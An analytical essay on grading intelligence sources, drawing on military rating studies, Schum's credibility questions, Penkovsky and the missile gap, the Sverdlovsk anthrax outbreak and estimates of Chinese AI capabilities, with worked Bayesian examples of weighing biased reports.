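In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace analyzed 695 ratings that US Army intelligence personnel had given to reports during field exercises. Icard (2024) writes in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* that 87 percent of the ratings had a matching letter and number, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up about three-quarters. The raters never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

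Some matching is expected, but this much looks like habit. The essay *From Unreliable Sources* quotes an explanation from the researchers Irwin and Mandel, who call B2 the "accountability sweet spot" because it lets a rater signal that a report is useful without seeming overconfident or uncritical.

The source also had the better grade in 75 of the mismatches, while the information had the better grade in only 12. So the raters were fairly willing to doubt a report from a good source but hardly ever credited a report from a poor one. Anyone who has to learn from biased observers needs that second kind of rating most. The exercises may have contained few such reports, but the Army and Navy forecasts of 1960 suggest that the same reluctance exists outside exercises.

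Raters also had more trouble with the number than with the letter. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' answers on 15 percent of the letters and 49 percent of the numbers. A flow chart meant to guide them to the right grade did not help.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, studied how people interpret grades that someone else has assigned. The subjects were 37 US Army captains finishing an intelligence course. In one task they had to decide which of two camps the enemy would attack, with one report pointing to each. One report had the better letter, which rates the source's reliability, and the other had the better number, which rates the report's accuracy. The captains chose the report with the better number in 72 percent of the pairs, and in 78 percent when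 they repeated the task two weeks later. Asked for probabilities, they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) a 75 percent chance of being true, on average, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) 38 percent.

The averages hide a lot of disagreement. When captains knew only that a source was "not usually reliable" (a D), some thought its report had about a 15 percent chance of being true and others as much as 70 percent. Two officers could therefore give a source the same D and mean quite different things by it.

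Samet also asked the captains to guess the missing number on a report when they could see only its letter. Ten of the 37 answered as if the letter were no guide to the number, which Samet thought the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected good letters to come with good numbers. Statistically, the 27 seem to me to have made the better guess, for the reason already given about good sources. I find it more troubling that 24 of the 37 said they could not truly choose the letter and the number independently when rating a single report.

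*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) describes similar tests on 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Each participant saw six combinations of grades, with no report attached. They scored each combination from 0 to 100 for how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered most of the questions twice so the researchers could check whether each person's answers were consistent.

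On most questions the letter and the number had about equal influence. The analysts thought an E1 report more likely to be accurate than an A5, as Samet's captains had, but the difference was small, and it disappeared for milder mismatches and among the public. When asked about trustworthiness, both groups relied more on the letter, apparently because the word "trustworthy" made them think about who was speaking, even though the researchers had asked about the information, not the source.

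People agreed with themselves most when the two grades differed moderately, as in A3, although the pattern was weaker among the public. An earlier, smaller study found the best agreement when the grades matched. Kelly and colleagues think that study's scoring formula produced its result, but they call the evidence on this point inconclusive. The analysts performed much like the public, but only 62 percent of them said they were familiar with the scales.

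They also cite work from 1978 suggesting that raters use the letter as a cue for the number, but not the other way round. If so, the source's reputation can count twice. A rater who distrusts a chip seller gives it a D and then, partly for that reason, marks its report down to a 4. The analyst who receives the D4 sees two apparently separate grounds for doubt, and may give the 4 more weight because it seems to be about the facts.

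None of these experiments tested whether reports rated B2 turn out to be true more often than reports rated C3, which is what an intelligence service most needs to know.

### Schum's five questions

Samet wanted to replace both grades with the probability that the report is true. That may be all a commander needs to decide which camp to reinforce. But an analyst deciding what to check next needs to know what is wrong with the source, and a single probability helps with that even less than a letter grade does.

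David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, developed a finer scheme with several colleagues. Suppose a visitor to a data center in Shanghai reports that it contains 50,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The analyst would ask five things:

- **Access:** Was the visitor inside the building, or repeating what someone else had said?
- **Competence:** Could the visitor tell an Nvidia server from a Huawei one?
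- **Accuracy of observation:** Did the visitor count the racks, or glance at them through a window?
- **Objectivity:** Did the visitor arrive at 50,000 from what was in the room, or from what they expected to find there?
- **Truthfulness:** Does the visitor believe the figure?

A lecture slide, *Tests of testimonial credibility* (1998), lists more detailed checks from Schum's work. Some would suit a courtroom, such as the witness's eyesight, memory and demeanor. Others work just as well for assessing AI programs: what the witness expected to see, what stake they have in the answer, and whether they have contradicted themselves before.

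A single letter grade doesn't show which of the five answers is bad. An honest engineer who has only heard rumors about a rival's chips and a well-placed executive who slants the facts might both get a D. The analyst should ask the engineer for the name of someone with better access to the chips. The executive already has that access, so the analyst needs to check the executive's account against shipping records or a second witness.

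Analysts also confuse knowledge with honesty. *Assessing the Believability of Evidence* (2016), a chapter of a textbook that Schum co-wrote, warns that they often treat an informant's competence as a reason to believe the informant, though competence and credibility are entirely separate. The mistake is easy to make with AI because many of the people who best understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them.

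The scheme separates two kinds of bias that a low letter grade would lump together. A liar fails on truthfulness, while someone who sincerely believes that China can only imitate fails on objectivity, and questioning them will not produce a confession. Selective reporting is harder to catch. A speaker who cited Kimi K3's overall ranking to Congress and left out its hacking scores would have passed all five tests.

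*From Unreliable Sources* objects that a source can pass on a message accurately without understanding or even believing it. That is true of a courier with a sealed envelope. The objection matters when rating Oleg Penkovsky, who sent the West both documents and his own opinions.

### Oleg Penkovsky in May 1961

Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. According to a CIA report dated May 16, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to think he had a tremendous ICBM program, but the program was practically nonexistent.

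His access was excellent in general but less certain on this point. Parkinson and Potter write that by the end of the case, in August 1962, he had supplied about 5,000 pages of Russian documents, more than 90% of them on military subjects. About half came from his own service's library, and he photographed the rest at a military academy or at the headquarters of the marshal in charge of missiles and artillery. But a military intelligence officer would not normally count Soviet missiles himself, so he had presumably heard about the state of the program from someone else.

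Hearsay puts another person between the event and the analyst. *From Unreliable Sources* suggests multiplying the reliability of each person in the chain, so if a colleague passes on 90 percent of a story that was only 50 percent intact, 45 percent of the original remains. Nobody had such figures for Penkovsky's conversations, but the multiplication shows why a careful witness cannot repair an earlier one's errors.

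When a spy photographs a document, analysts don't have to rely on the spy's memory or judgment of what it says, but they still have to ask whether it is genuine, whether its author was right, and why the spy chose that page over another. Penkovsky's documents included a top-secret bulletin for the Soviet missile troops, from which CIA analysts learned how missile units were organized, how they were connected to the high command, and what they did at each level of alert. This was extremely valuable, but analysts can't tell how many launchers exist from how the units are organized. Penkovsky made the claim most directly relevant to the missile gap in conversation.

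His motives are the hardest part to rate. Someone who volunteers to spy has an interest in seeming important, and so a reason to offer dramatic secrets. But a report of a vast hidden missile force would have been at least as dramatic as his report of a hoax, and it would have matched what many of his listeners already believed. He could also have been a Soviet plant. Moscow might have wanted Washington to relax while the real force grew, but Khrushchev had spent years trying to convince the world that the force was already large, and a plant with this message would have wrecked that effort. The content of the report therefore counted modestly in his favor. It was not proof, as an Air Force officer who believed in a large hidden force could reasonably have pointed out.

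Under the 2003 NATO definitions, his letter rating would have been an F, or at best a C, since the relationship was new. The number rating would have depended on what the rater compared his report with. It would have been a 5 compared with the existing estimates, which projected well over a hundred launchers for that summer, but at least a 3 compared with what anyone had observed, because three years of searching had turned up almost no launch sites. Parkinson and Potter write that the idea of a small Soviet program was "almost heretical" at the time. A rater who treats the official estimate as fact will mark down the reports that could correct it.

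Penkovsky's word alone could not have settled the question even if everyone had trusted him, because he said "practically nonexistent" and gave no number. He also said that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles because its whole economy served the effort, which was compatible with much of the Air Force's forecast for later years. The agencies' June estimate, issued three weeks after his report, still put the force at 50 to 100 launchers. Satellite photographs settled the question by September.

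Still, his testimony weakened the old position, especially alongside signs of a newer missile. Roland Inlow, one of the CIA officers responsible for the missile estimates, read the first report from the meetings and recognized that, after three years of urgent collection, the evidence of Soviet missile production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

### Jensen Huang on smuggled chips and on Huawei

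The same questions apply to Jensen Huang's reported statement to Congress in March 2025 that there was no evidence of Nvidia chips being diverted to China. As Nvidia's chief executive, Huang was highly competent on the subject of chips. His access was good up to the point of sale and much poorer after that, because a company sees its own orders and deliveries but not necessarily what later buyers do with the goods. The accuracy of his observation depended on how hard Nvidia had looked for diverted chips.

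Objectivity was the main weakness. Nvidia earned money from the sales and risked tighter controls if the answer was yes, so it had little reason to look for bad news. Whether Huang was truthful is still unresolved, because his defense is that the company did not know. The information deserved a 4 or a 5 when he gave it, because Singapore had already arrested people on suspicion of such smuggling. An analyst who saw only "chief executive of Nvidia, B" would have missed most of this.

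Huang's argument that shutting American suppliers out of China could help Huawei gain scale needs a separate rating. Nvidia competes with Huawei for customers, so Huang probably hears early when Chinese buyers start to switch, although he cannot see inside Huawei's factories. His financial interest is as strong as before. But this claim is partly a forecast, and a forecast cannot be rated for accuracy of observation. The nearest substitute is the accuracy of his earlier forecasts.

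The false denial is a poor guide to Huang's reliability as a forecaster, because it was a statement about the present, on a subject where looking harder would have helped. It should lower an analyst's trust in Nvidia's assurances about its customers, perhaps to a D, and it is some reason to discount other claims that serve the company's interests. But Huang should be rated F as a forecaster of Chinese chip makers' progress until someone has scored a reasonable number of his dated predictions about them. He therefore needs at least two letters, although the code provides only one per source.

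The Huawei claim would also be hard to score as it stands, because "could help" is compatible with almost any outcome. An analyst would have to turn it into something like "if the ban continues, Huawei will ship at least twice as many AI chips in 2028 as in 2026". Even if that came true, Huawei might have grown as fast without the ban.

### Keeping a record

*From Unreliable Sources* defines a source's reliability in the usual way, as the share of its claims on a topic that turned out to be true. To measure this, the analyst needs a written record of each claim's date, exact words and audience, the result that would prove it wrong and, later, what happened.

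A source's track record is often too short to show much. A source that gets four out of five claims right looks like a B, but someone guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would do at least that well 19 percent of the time. Splitting the record by topic makes each part more relevant but leaves even fewer claims to judge by.

A hostile source can also deliberately build a good record. *From Unreliable Sources* describes an adversary who supplies a stream of true but trivial reports and then slips in one damaging lie. A simple count of accurate reports would give that source a high rating just as it told the lie. Analysts can reduce the risk by leaving claims that were already public out of the count, and by keeping a separate score for claims that would have changed a decision.

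Even a very short record might have helped in 1960. By then it was clear that Army intelligence had been right to dissent in 1957 from the joint projection of 500 Bison bombers. Officials who remembered this would have had a reason to take the Army's low missile figures more seriously, whatever they thought of its motives. But this was only one case, and a service that habitually guessed low would have done well on bombers and badly on medium-range missiles, which the Soviets were building in greater numbers than anyone expected. A fair record has to include cases where guessing low was wrong as well as cases where it was right.

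A record also helps when a source's rating changes, because analysts may not revise the conclusions they drew from that source. In two experiments, intelligence analysts received new information about how reliable their sources were. One experiment used a few pieces of intelligence and a two-way reliability rating, and the other used more sources and a five-point scale. The analysts were less likely to change their judgments significantly when they had a large amount of material. The rating scales also differed, so volume may not be the whole explanation, but the result is plausible. An analyst with three hundred reports probably can't remember which ones came from the discredited source, as an analyst with three could.

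After Huang's admission in December 2026, any estimate of China's chip supply that had relied on Nvidia's assurances needed to be rechecked. An analyst who had noted which estimates relied on them could find those estimates in a few minutes.

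## Working out what a source could not see

A source with an excellent record can still mislead an analyst about something it had no way of observing. Schum's question about access asks whether the source was there at all. To get further, the analyst can write four lists before deciding what a report means:

1. What the source observed for itself.
2. What other people told it.
3. What somebody chose to show it.
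4. What it would probably have missed, even if it was there.

A visitor who toured a data center can honestly report seeing racks of chips, but the host picked the building, so the third list has to be separate from the first. The fourth list is the hardest to write because reports describe what a source noticed. It helps to assume the claim is true and ask what the source would then have seen, and to check whether the source noticed other events that certainly happened.

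### When silence is evidence

A source's silence counts against a claim if the source would probably have noticed and reported something had the claim been true. How much it counts depends on how much the source covered and how large the supposed secret is.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country has a secret missile program. Cameras have photographed 60 percent of the places where launch sites could be, and interpreters have found nothing. If the program has a single site, the search had a 40 percent chance of missing it. In 1,000 such cases, 500 countries would have a program, and the search would miss 200 of them. It would also find nothing in the 500 countries without a program. The search would therefore find nothing in 700 cases, and in 200 of those, or 29 percent, the country would have a program.

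If the program has ten sites, each placed independently of the others, the chance of missing all ten is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 10,000. The probability that such a program exists therefore falls almost to zero. The same photographs are much stronger evidence against a large program than against a small one.

The result for ten sites depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show:

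| Assumed program | Chance of finding nothing if it exists | Probability that it exists, after the search |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 40% | 29% |
| Ten independent sites | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Ten independent sites, but interpreters recognize only half of those photographed | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Ten sites, with a one-in-ten chance that the builders kept them all out of the cameras' view | 10% | 9% |
| Ten sites close together, so that the cameras cover all or none | 40% | 29% |

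If there is a modest chance that the other side knows where the cameras are pointed, the program is about 900 times as likely as it would be if the sites were independent. An analyst who treats a source's silence as evidence that there is no program therefore needs a reason to think that the source's blind spots and the other side's hiding places are unrelated.

### The search for Soviet launch sites

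In early 1960 the US Air Force had a closely held list of suspected Soviet ICBM sites. The Air Force briefed the other intelligence agencies on its conclusions but didn't give their joint missile committee the supporting data. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to request a written version from his own service, a request that Parkinson and Potter describe as, in effect, a summons.

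By April a working group had evaluated about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the missile test range at Tyuratam, which was already known. It rated none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined. It rated the rest, nearly 80, as doubtful or ruled them out.

These locations were on the list because somebody had a reason to suspect them. Rejecting most of them removed much of the evidence for a large deployment, but it was not a search of the rest of the Soviet Union. The Air Force's reply that the collectors were missing the rest of the deployment was reasonable for U-2 photographs. It was a weaker answer to the CIA's argument about construction workers and factories, because the Air Force had to assume that every other method of collection had missed those too.

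That summer the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700. A larger program should have been easier to find, so the lack of sightings became harder to explain. In the Air Force's defense, most of those launchers were not due for years, and nobody can photograph a site before construction starts. The lack of sightings was therefore stronger evidence against the forecasts for 1961 than against those for 1963.

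That October, a new type of missile exploded at Tyuratam, and the Soviet press never mentioned it. American analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown in from Moscow and from Dnepropetrovsk, a missile-building city, and that testing then stopped for three months. Moscow Radio announced that the commander of the rocket forces had died in an air crash. From these clues and later reports from informants, analysts worked out that there had been a disaster. So the collectors could detect a large event that Moscow was hiding, at least in a place they were already watching, but the Air Force was worried about the places they were not watching.

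One of the four "possible" sites, Plesetsk, turned out to be real. Another was Polyarnyy Ural, where a panel of experts had expected the first operational missiles in 1959 because construction there resembled Tyuratam's. The Soviets abandoned the work that year.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, which suggested that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

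The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to help assess its evidence. He thought the Soviet explanation, bad meat, might be right. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that textbooks said anthrax took about a week to develop, yet new cases had appeared for six weeks. That seemed to fit meat, which people could keep in a refrigerator and eat later, better than a cloud of spores, which would soon blow away. One of the CIA's main sources was a doctor who had emigrated to Israel and had not treated any of the patients.

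In August 1986 Meselson met four Soviet physicians in Moscow who had dealt with the outbreak. In April 1988 a Soviet delegation presented the same account to more than 200 American scientists and arms-control specialists. Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988) called the account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. The Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg had gone further after a trip to Moscow in 1986, writing that it was "very likely to be true", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*.

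Meselson had observed very little himself. The physicians had told him how many people fell ill, where the meat came from, and how a 29-ton lot of contaminated bone meal had infected the animals. The delegation also showed American audiences color photographs from autopsies, including one of a man's intestines covered with bleeding sores. The photographs may well have been genuine, but a Soviet physician had selected them. Meselson had no access to most of what could distinguish a leak from bad meat, including the city, the survivors, the victims' addresses, and the hospital records, which the KGB had seized.

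The physicians also had blind spots. According to Meselson's article, doctors find it difficult or impossible to tell airborne from food-borne anthrax by symptoms alone, so a doctor could have described every patient honestly without knowing how any of them had caught the disease. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four Meselson met in Moscow, had worked in the intensive care unit and later helped write the paper that disproved the official story.

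Donald Ellis, an American physicist who spoke fluent Russian, worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979 and noticed nothing unusual. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), his account increased Meselson's doubts about a leak. It should have had little effect on them, because Ellis had missed events that even the Soviet account acknowledged: 96 people fell ill, 64 died, the authorities broadcast warnings on the radio, and about 300 stray dogs were destroyed. He could just as easily have missed signs of a leak. At most, his account was evidence against émigré reports that a thousand people had died.

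Meselson knew he needed to see the city and kept asking to go. A cable from the U.S. Embassy in Moscow records him saying that the Soviet explanation was plausible but that whether it was truthful was another question. He now says that readers of his 1988 article mistook his summary of Soviet claims for his own belief. His complaint is only partly fair, because the article also said that further Soviet documentation could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural.

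### What the fieldwork found

Meselson finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains how the team managed without the confiscated records. The Russian government had used KGB files to compile a list of 68 dead so that it could compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist and Meselson's wife, directed interviews with relatives to find out where the victims had been in early April. The team also checked gravestones and studied pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.

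Of the 66 patients who could be mapped, 60 had worked, lived or attended army reserve classes in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running south from Compound 19 to the city limit. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. The reserve classes began on Monday, April 2, and the first person fell ill two days later. Between those dates, the wind blew along that line only on April 2. Illness from contaminated meat would not have followed the wind. Russian pathologists who had performed the autopsies also published evidence that the dead had inhaled the spores.

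The long run of cases that had made Meselson doubt a leak was in fact compatible with one. In experiments, spores survived in monkeys' lungs for weeks, and some animals fell ill as late as about 90 days after exposure. Researchers had published such results in the 1950s and 1960s, so they could have corrected him even without better access to Sverdlovsk. He had also noticed in 1980 that four of the affected villages lay in a straight line, but he thought a highway might explain it.

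The fieldwork established where the spores came from and what day they escaped, but it could not show what Compound 19 had been doing with them. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, an amount that defensive research could explain. American intelligence analysts thought the release must have involved pounds. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the Soviet program who defected, said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

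### Unreleased models and guided visits

Outsiders cannot test the models that a Chinese laboratory keeps to itself. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez, director of security intelligence at TrustedSec, says that such models exist and leave outsiders with "limited visibility into their true capabilities". That limited visibility is a good reason to widen an estimate of the laboratory's capabilities in both directions.

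A single hidden model is harder to find than a single launch site. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a laboratory has a model much better than its public one, and a 20 percent chance that word of such a model would have got out by now. Hearing nothing lowers the 50 percent only to 44. If the claim is instead that ten laboratories each have such a model, silence lowers the same 50 percent to about 10, as long as each laboratory's secrets leak independently. If all ten were under one government secrecy order, silence would lower the estimate less, closer to the case of one laboratory. A model in wide use would be harder to hide, because it would need many chips and have many users who might talk about it.

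Visiting the laboratory can help, but the host controls most of what a visitor sees. Meselson hoped to visit Sverdlovsk in the early 1980s, but the trip fell through. Beforehand, a senior CIA official had given him the exact coordinates of Compound 19, in case his hosts took him to a chocolate factory and said it was the laboratory.

A visitor to an AI laboratory needs something similar, such as a set of unpublished test problems, chosen beforehand and without the host's help. If the laboratory lets the visitor run them, the result is much more informative than a demonstration on tasks the laboratory picked. A refusal is only weak evidence that the model is weak, since any company might want to protect an unreleased product. If a laboratory shows ten visitors the same server hall, their combined reports still cover only that hall.

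The host may also have prepared the staff. In notes on a Moscow meeting about biological weapons, Lederberg (1986) recorded that all but one of the Soviet scientists had very little background in the subject. The exception told Lederberg that he and a colleague had briefed the others about a week earlier. A visitor who hears the same answer from six engineers should find out whether they had a similar briefing.

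### Procurement notices and databases

Documents written for a domestic audience are less likely to be staged for foreigners. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 public notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the Chinese military asked companies for AI-related goods and services. The three researchers used a language model to translate the notices and then read a large subset themselves.

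The military wanted tools to find American ships and submarines, recognize people by their gait, generate and detect deepfakes, and predict political unrest from news and social media. One notice asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small, and many of the deadlines were three to six months away, which suggests the notices were for experiments and prototypes.

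The notices are fairly good evidence of what parts of the military wanted, because a company cannot supply the right system if the notice misdescribes it. They do not show what the military has, and Probasco and colleagues had no information on whether the projects produced anything that worked or that the military adopted. A request for software to control 80 aircraft does not prove that China can already do this, and may even suggest that the unit asking for it lacked such software at the time.

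CSET has also studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts awarded in the same two years. An award shows that the military has gone a step further and chosen a supplier, but the supplier still has to deliver a system that works, and soldiers have to use it.

Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems in the public notices they collected. An analyst can infer almost nothing from this about whether China is building AI-enabled weapons. The collection contains no classified documents, and the notices were meant especially to attract companies that had not worked with the military before, so it would probably contain few requests for major weapons even if China were building them.

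Because the notices are sensitive and no longer online, the researchers omit references to individual notices and invite readers to contact them about sources. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the quotations. If a later search finds fewer notices, the military may have bought less AI, or it may have moved its requests to where the public cannot see them.

Restrictions on academic databases would cause the same difficulty. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 articles from China's largest academic database, CNKI, all with the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. That search would miss an article on recognizing submarines by their sound if its title left out either word, and it could not find secret research. If China closed part of the database to foreigners, they would find fewer articles even if Chinese researchers were writing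 more. An analyst comparing one year with another should record the search terms, the date and which parts of the database were open.

### Chinese estimates of American military AI

Chinese experts have made similar mistakes about the United States. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* assesses 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics. The experts tended to credit the American military with more AI than public reporting supported, and some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and deployments. CSET compares their fears to the Cold War "missile gap," when Americans overestimated the Soviet missile arsenal.

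Treating a projection as a description of the present is much like treating a procurement notice as proof that a weapon exists. Openness may make this mistake easier, because a foreign reader can find an announced American plan more readily than evidence of what became of it. The fourth list would help a Chinese analyst avoid it. A planning document from 2016 cannot mention a delay or cancellation in 2018, so the lack of any mention is not evidence that the plan went ahead on schedule.

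CSET's comparison is limited too, because it measured the Chinese estimates against public reporting, which would miss secret American programs. Some of the experts may therefore have been less wrong than they appear, though that would not excuse the use of outdated figures.

The experts also had a motive to portray America as ahead, since they often cited the gap as a reason to invest more in Chinese military AI. They may still have believed the gap was real. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which covers articles from 1988 to 2022, likewise finds considerable admiration for American leadership in AI and more talk of catching up than of overtaking. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two studies cover overlapping years and similar kinds of authors, and may have counted some of the same articles.

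## Calculating how far a biased report should move an estimate

The Chinese experts who described the American military as far ahead in AI also wanted China to invest more in military AI. Many of them would probably have said so even if the lead had been small, so their articles are weak evidence of a large one. An analyst can calculate how far a report should change an opinion by estimating how likely the source would be to make the same claim if it were true and if it were false.

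### Bayes' rule for a biased source

Suppose an intelligence agency warns that a foreign laboratory has a secret model far better than its public one. Before the warning, an analyst put the chance of this at 30 percent. The agency would issue this warning 90 percent of the time if such a model existed and 80 percent of the time if it did not.

In 1,000 such cases, the model would exist in 300, and the agency would raise the alarm in 270 of those. It would also raise the alarm in 560 of the 700 cases with no such model. Of the 830 alarms, 270, or 32.5 percent, would be justified. The warning should therefore raise the analyst's estimate from 30 percent to about 33 percent.

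The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the warning, the odds that the model existed were 300 to 700, and after it they are 270 to 560. The warning multiplied the 300 by 0.9 and the 700 by 0.8, so it multiplied the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. This number is the likelihood ratio: how probable the report is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The general rule takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman:

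*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

Bias weakens a report mainly by raising the denominator of the ratio, which is the chance that the agency would raise the alarm if the model did not exist. A more careful agency might also raise the alarm 90 percent of the time when the model existed, but only 10 percent of the time when it did not. Its ratio would be nine, and its warning would raise the analyst's estimate from 30 percent to 79 percent. The two agencies are equally good at reporting real models, but the first one's alarm is weak evidence because the agency would probably have raised it even if there were no model.

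Silence from the alarmist agency is more informative. The agency stays quiet 10 percent of the time if the model exists and 20 percent of the time if it does not. That ratio of one half means its silence should lower the analyst's estimate from 30 percent to 18 percent.

### Where the ratio comes from

Analysts have to base the likelihood ratio on how the source behaves. They can use a source's motive to predict the direction of its bias, but not how often that bias changes what it reports. The denominator is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were false, and the best evidence for it is how often the source made such claims in past cases where they turned out to be false.

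The US Air Force predicted a huge Soviet bomber force and then a huge missile force, and neither arrived when predicted. Both were false alarms, but two cases are too few to conclude that the Air Force would always raise one. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary case with a false alarm and one without, giving three out of four, or 75 percent.

The numerator requires separate evidence, from cases where the threat was real, because even a service with an interest in alarm can miss a real threat. Garthoff notes that the low estimates of Soviet medium bombers caused no dispute among the agencies, so the Air Force evidently accepted them too.

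Sources can also mislead by what they leave out. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) distinguish bias by commission, where the source may send a false signal, from bias by omission, where it may fail to send a true one. Suppose a laboratory never publishes a bad test score and publishes a good one 80 percent of the time. Any score it publishes is genuine. If it publishes nothing, an analyst who thought good and bad scores equally likely should put the chance of a good score at one in six.

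### When the bias itself is uncertain

Usually the analyst does not know how biased a source is. Suppose it is equally likely to be the careful agency, with a ratio of nine, or one that raises the alarm 90 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true, with a ratio of one. The analyst should average the probabilities of an alarm before calculating the ratio. If the claim is true, either agency raises the alarm 90 percent of the time. If it is false, the careful agency raises it 10 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, for an average of 50. The ratio is therefore 90/50, or 1.8, which raises an estimate of 30 percent to 44 percent. Averaging the two ratios instead would give five and wrongly raise the estimate to 68 percent.

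The alarm should also lower the analyst's trust in the source, because a hopeless agency raises alarms more often than a careful one. The chance that this agency is careful falls from 50 percent to 27 percent, so a second alarm from it should move the estimate less.

A report can be much less informative when the analyst doesn't know the direction of the speaker's bias. Suppose two advisers see the same evidence. The alarmist raises the alarm 95 percent of the time when it is justified and 80 percent when it is not. The reluctant adviser raises it 20 percent of the time when it is justified and 5 percent when it is not. If the analyst initially puts the chance that alarm is justified at 30 percent, an alarm from the alarmist raises that estimate to 34 percent, and one from the reluctant adviser raises it to 63 percent. If the analyst thinks the speaker is equally likely to be either, the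 estimate rises to 37 percent. Demis Hassabis's remark that Chinese models were only months behind poses this problem, because Google DeepMind has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down Chinese progress.

In extreme cases, a report should make a listener believe its claim less. This happens when the listener thinks the source is more likely to state the opposite of the truth than the truth. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) considers how negative information about a candidate could strengthen a rational voter's good opinion. That reaction alone doesn't prove motivated reasoning, though psychologists sometimes treat it as a sign of it.

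### Calvert's case for biased advisers

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. He assumed only that decision makers want the best outcome and that their knowledge and the advice they receive are imperfect. His argument does not require biased advice to be cheaper or valuable in itself.

For example, an official is deciding whether to pay for an emergency program against the secret foreign model. The official puts the chance that the model exists at 30 percent and will pay only if that estimate rises above 50 percent. In 1,000 such cases, an official with no adviser would never pay and would be right 700 times.

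A neutral adviser, who is right 65 percent of the time whether or not the model exists, would raise the alarm in 195 of the 300 real cases and 245 of the 700 others. After an alarm, the chance that the model exists would be 195 in 440, or 44 percent. The official still would not pay, so the neutral adviser would never change the decision.

The reluctant adviser would raise the alarm in only 60 of the real cases and 35 of the others. But after one of those alarms, the chance that the case was real would be 63 percent, and the official would pay. The official would be right 725 times in 1,000. Both advisers have about equally good evidence. The reluctant one is more useful because that adviser needs stronger evidence to raise the alarm, so the official can act on it when it comes.

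*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy, where a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to the harm a proposal would do. Such advice resembles a statement against interest, though an adviser with a strong leaning may lose nothing by departing from it.

The result holds only if the official knows which way the adviser leans and already leans the same way. An official who started at 70 percent would do better with the alarmist, whose silence would lower the estimate to 37 percent and stop the payment. The adviser must also be reducing the evidence to a simple recommendation. If the official could read the evidence directly, it would not matter which adviser supplied it. Finally, the adviser must sometimes depart from the bias, because the official would learn nothing from an adviser who never raised the alarm.

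Advisers may also adjust their advice to get the decision they want. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader choosing between a politically aligned adviser and a better informed but more biased one. The leader may drop the aligned adviser so that the informed one keeps telling the truth. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser. Outsiders shouldn't read too much into a government's choice of experts, since a policy maker may consult them partly to convince other people, as in *Learning and Signalling* (1997), which builds on Calvert's model.

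People find this reasoning difficult. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants guessed the color of a ball drawn from an urn after consulting one of two experts. In one version, eight of the ten balls were blue. The first expert knew the color 70 percent of the time and otherwise said "red". The second knew it only 30 percent of the time and otherwise said "blue".

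The first expert was more reliable, but the advice was useless because a participant who heard "red" should still have guessed blue, and would have been right 80 percent of the time with or without the advice. Following the second expert would have raised this to 86 percent. Participants chose the more reliable expert in about three-quarters of their decisions. An analyst who always turns to the source with the best letter grade would make the same mistake.

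### The pause in Soviet missile tests

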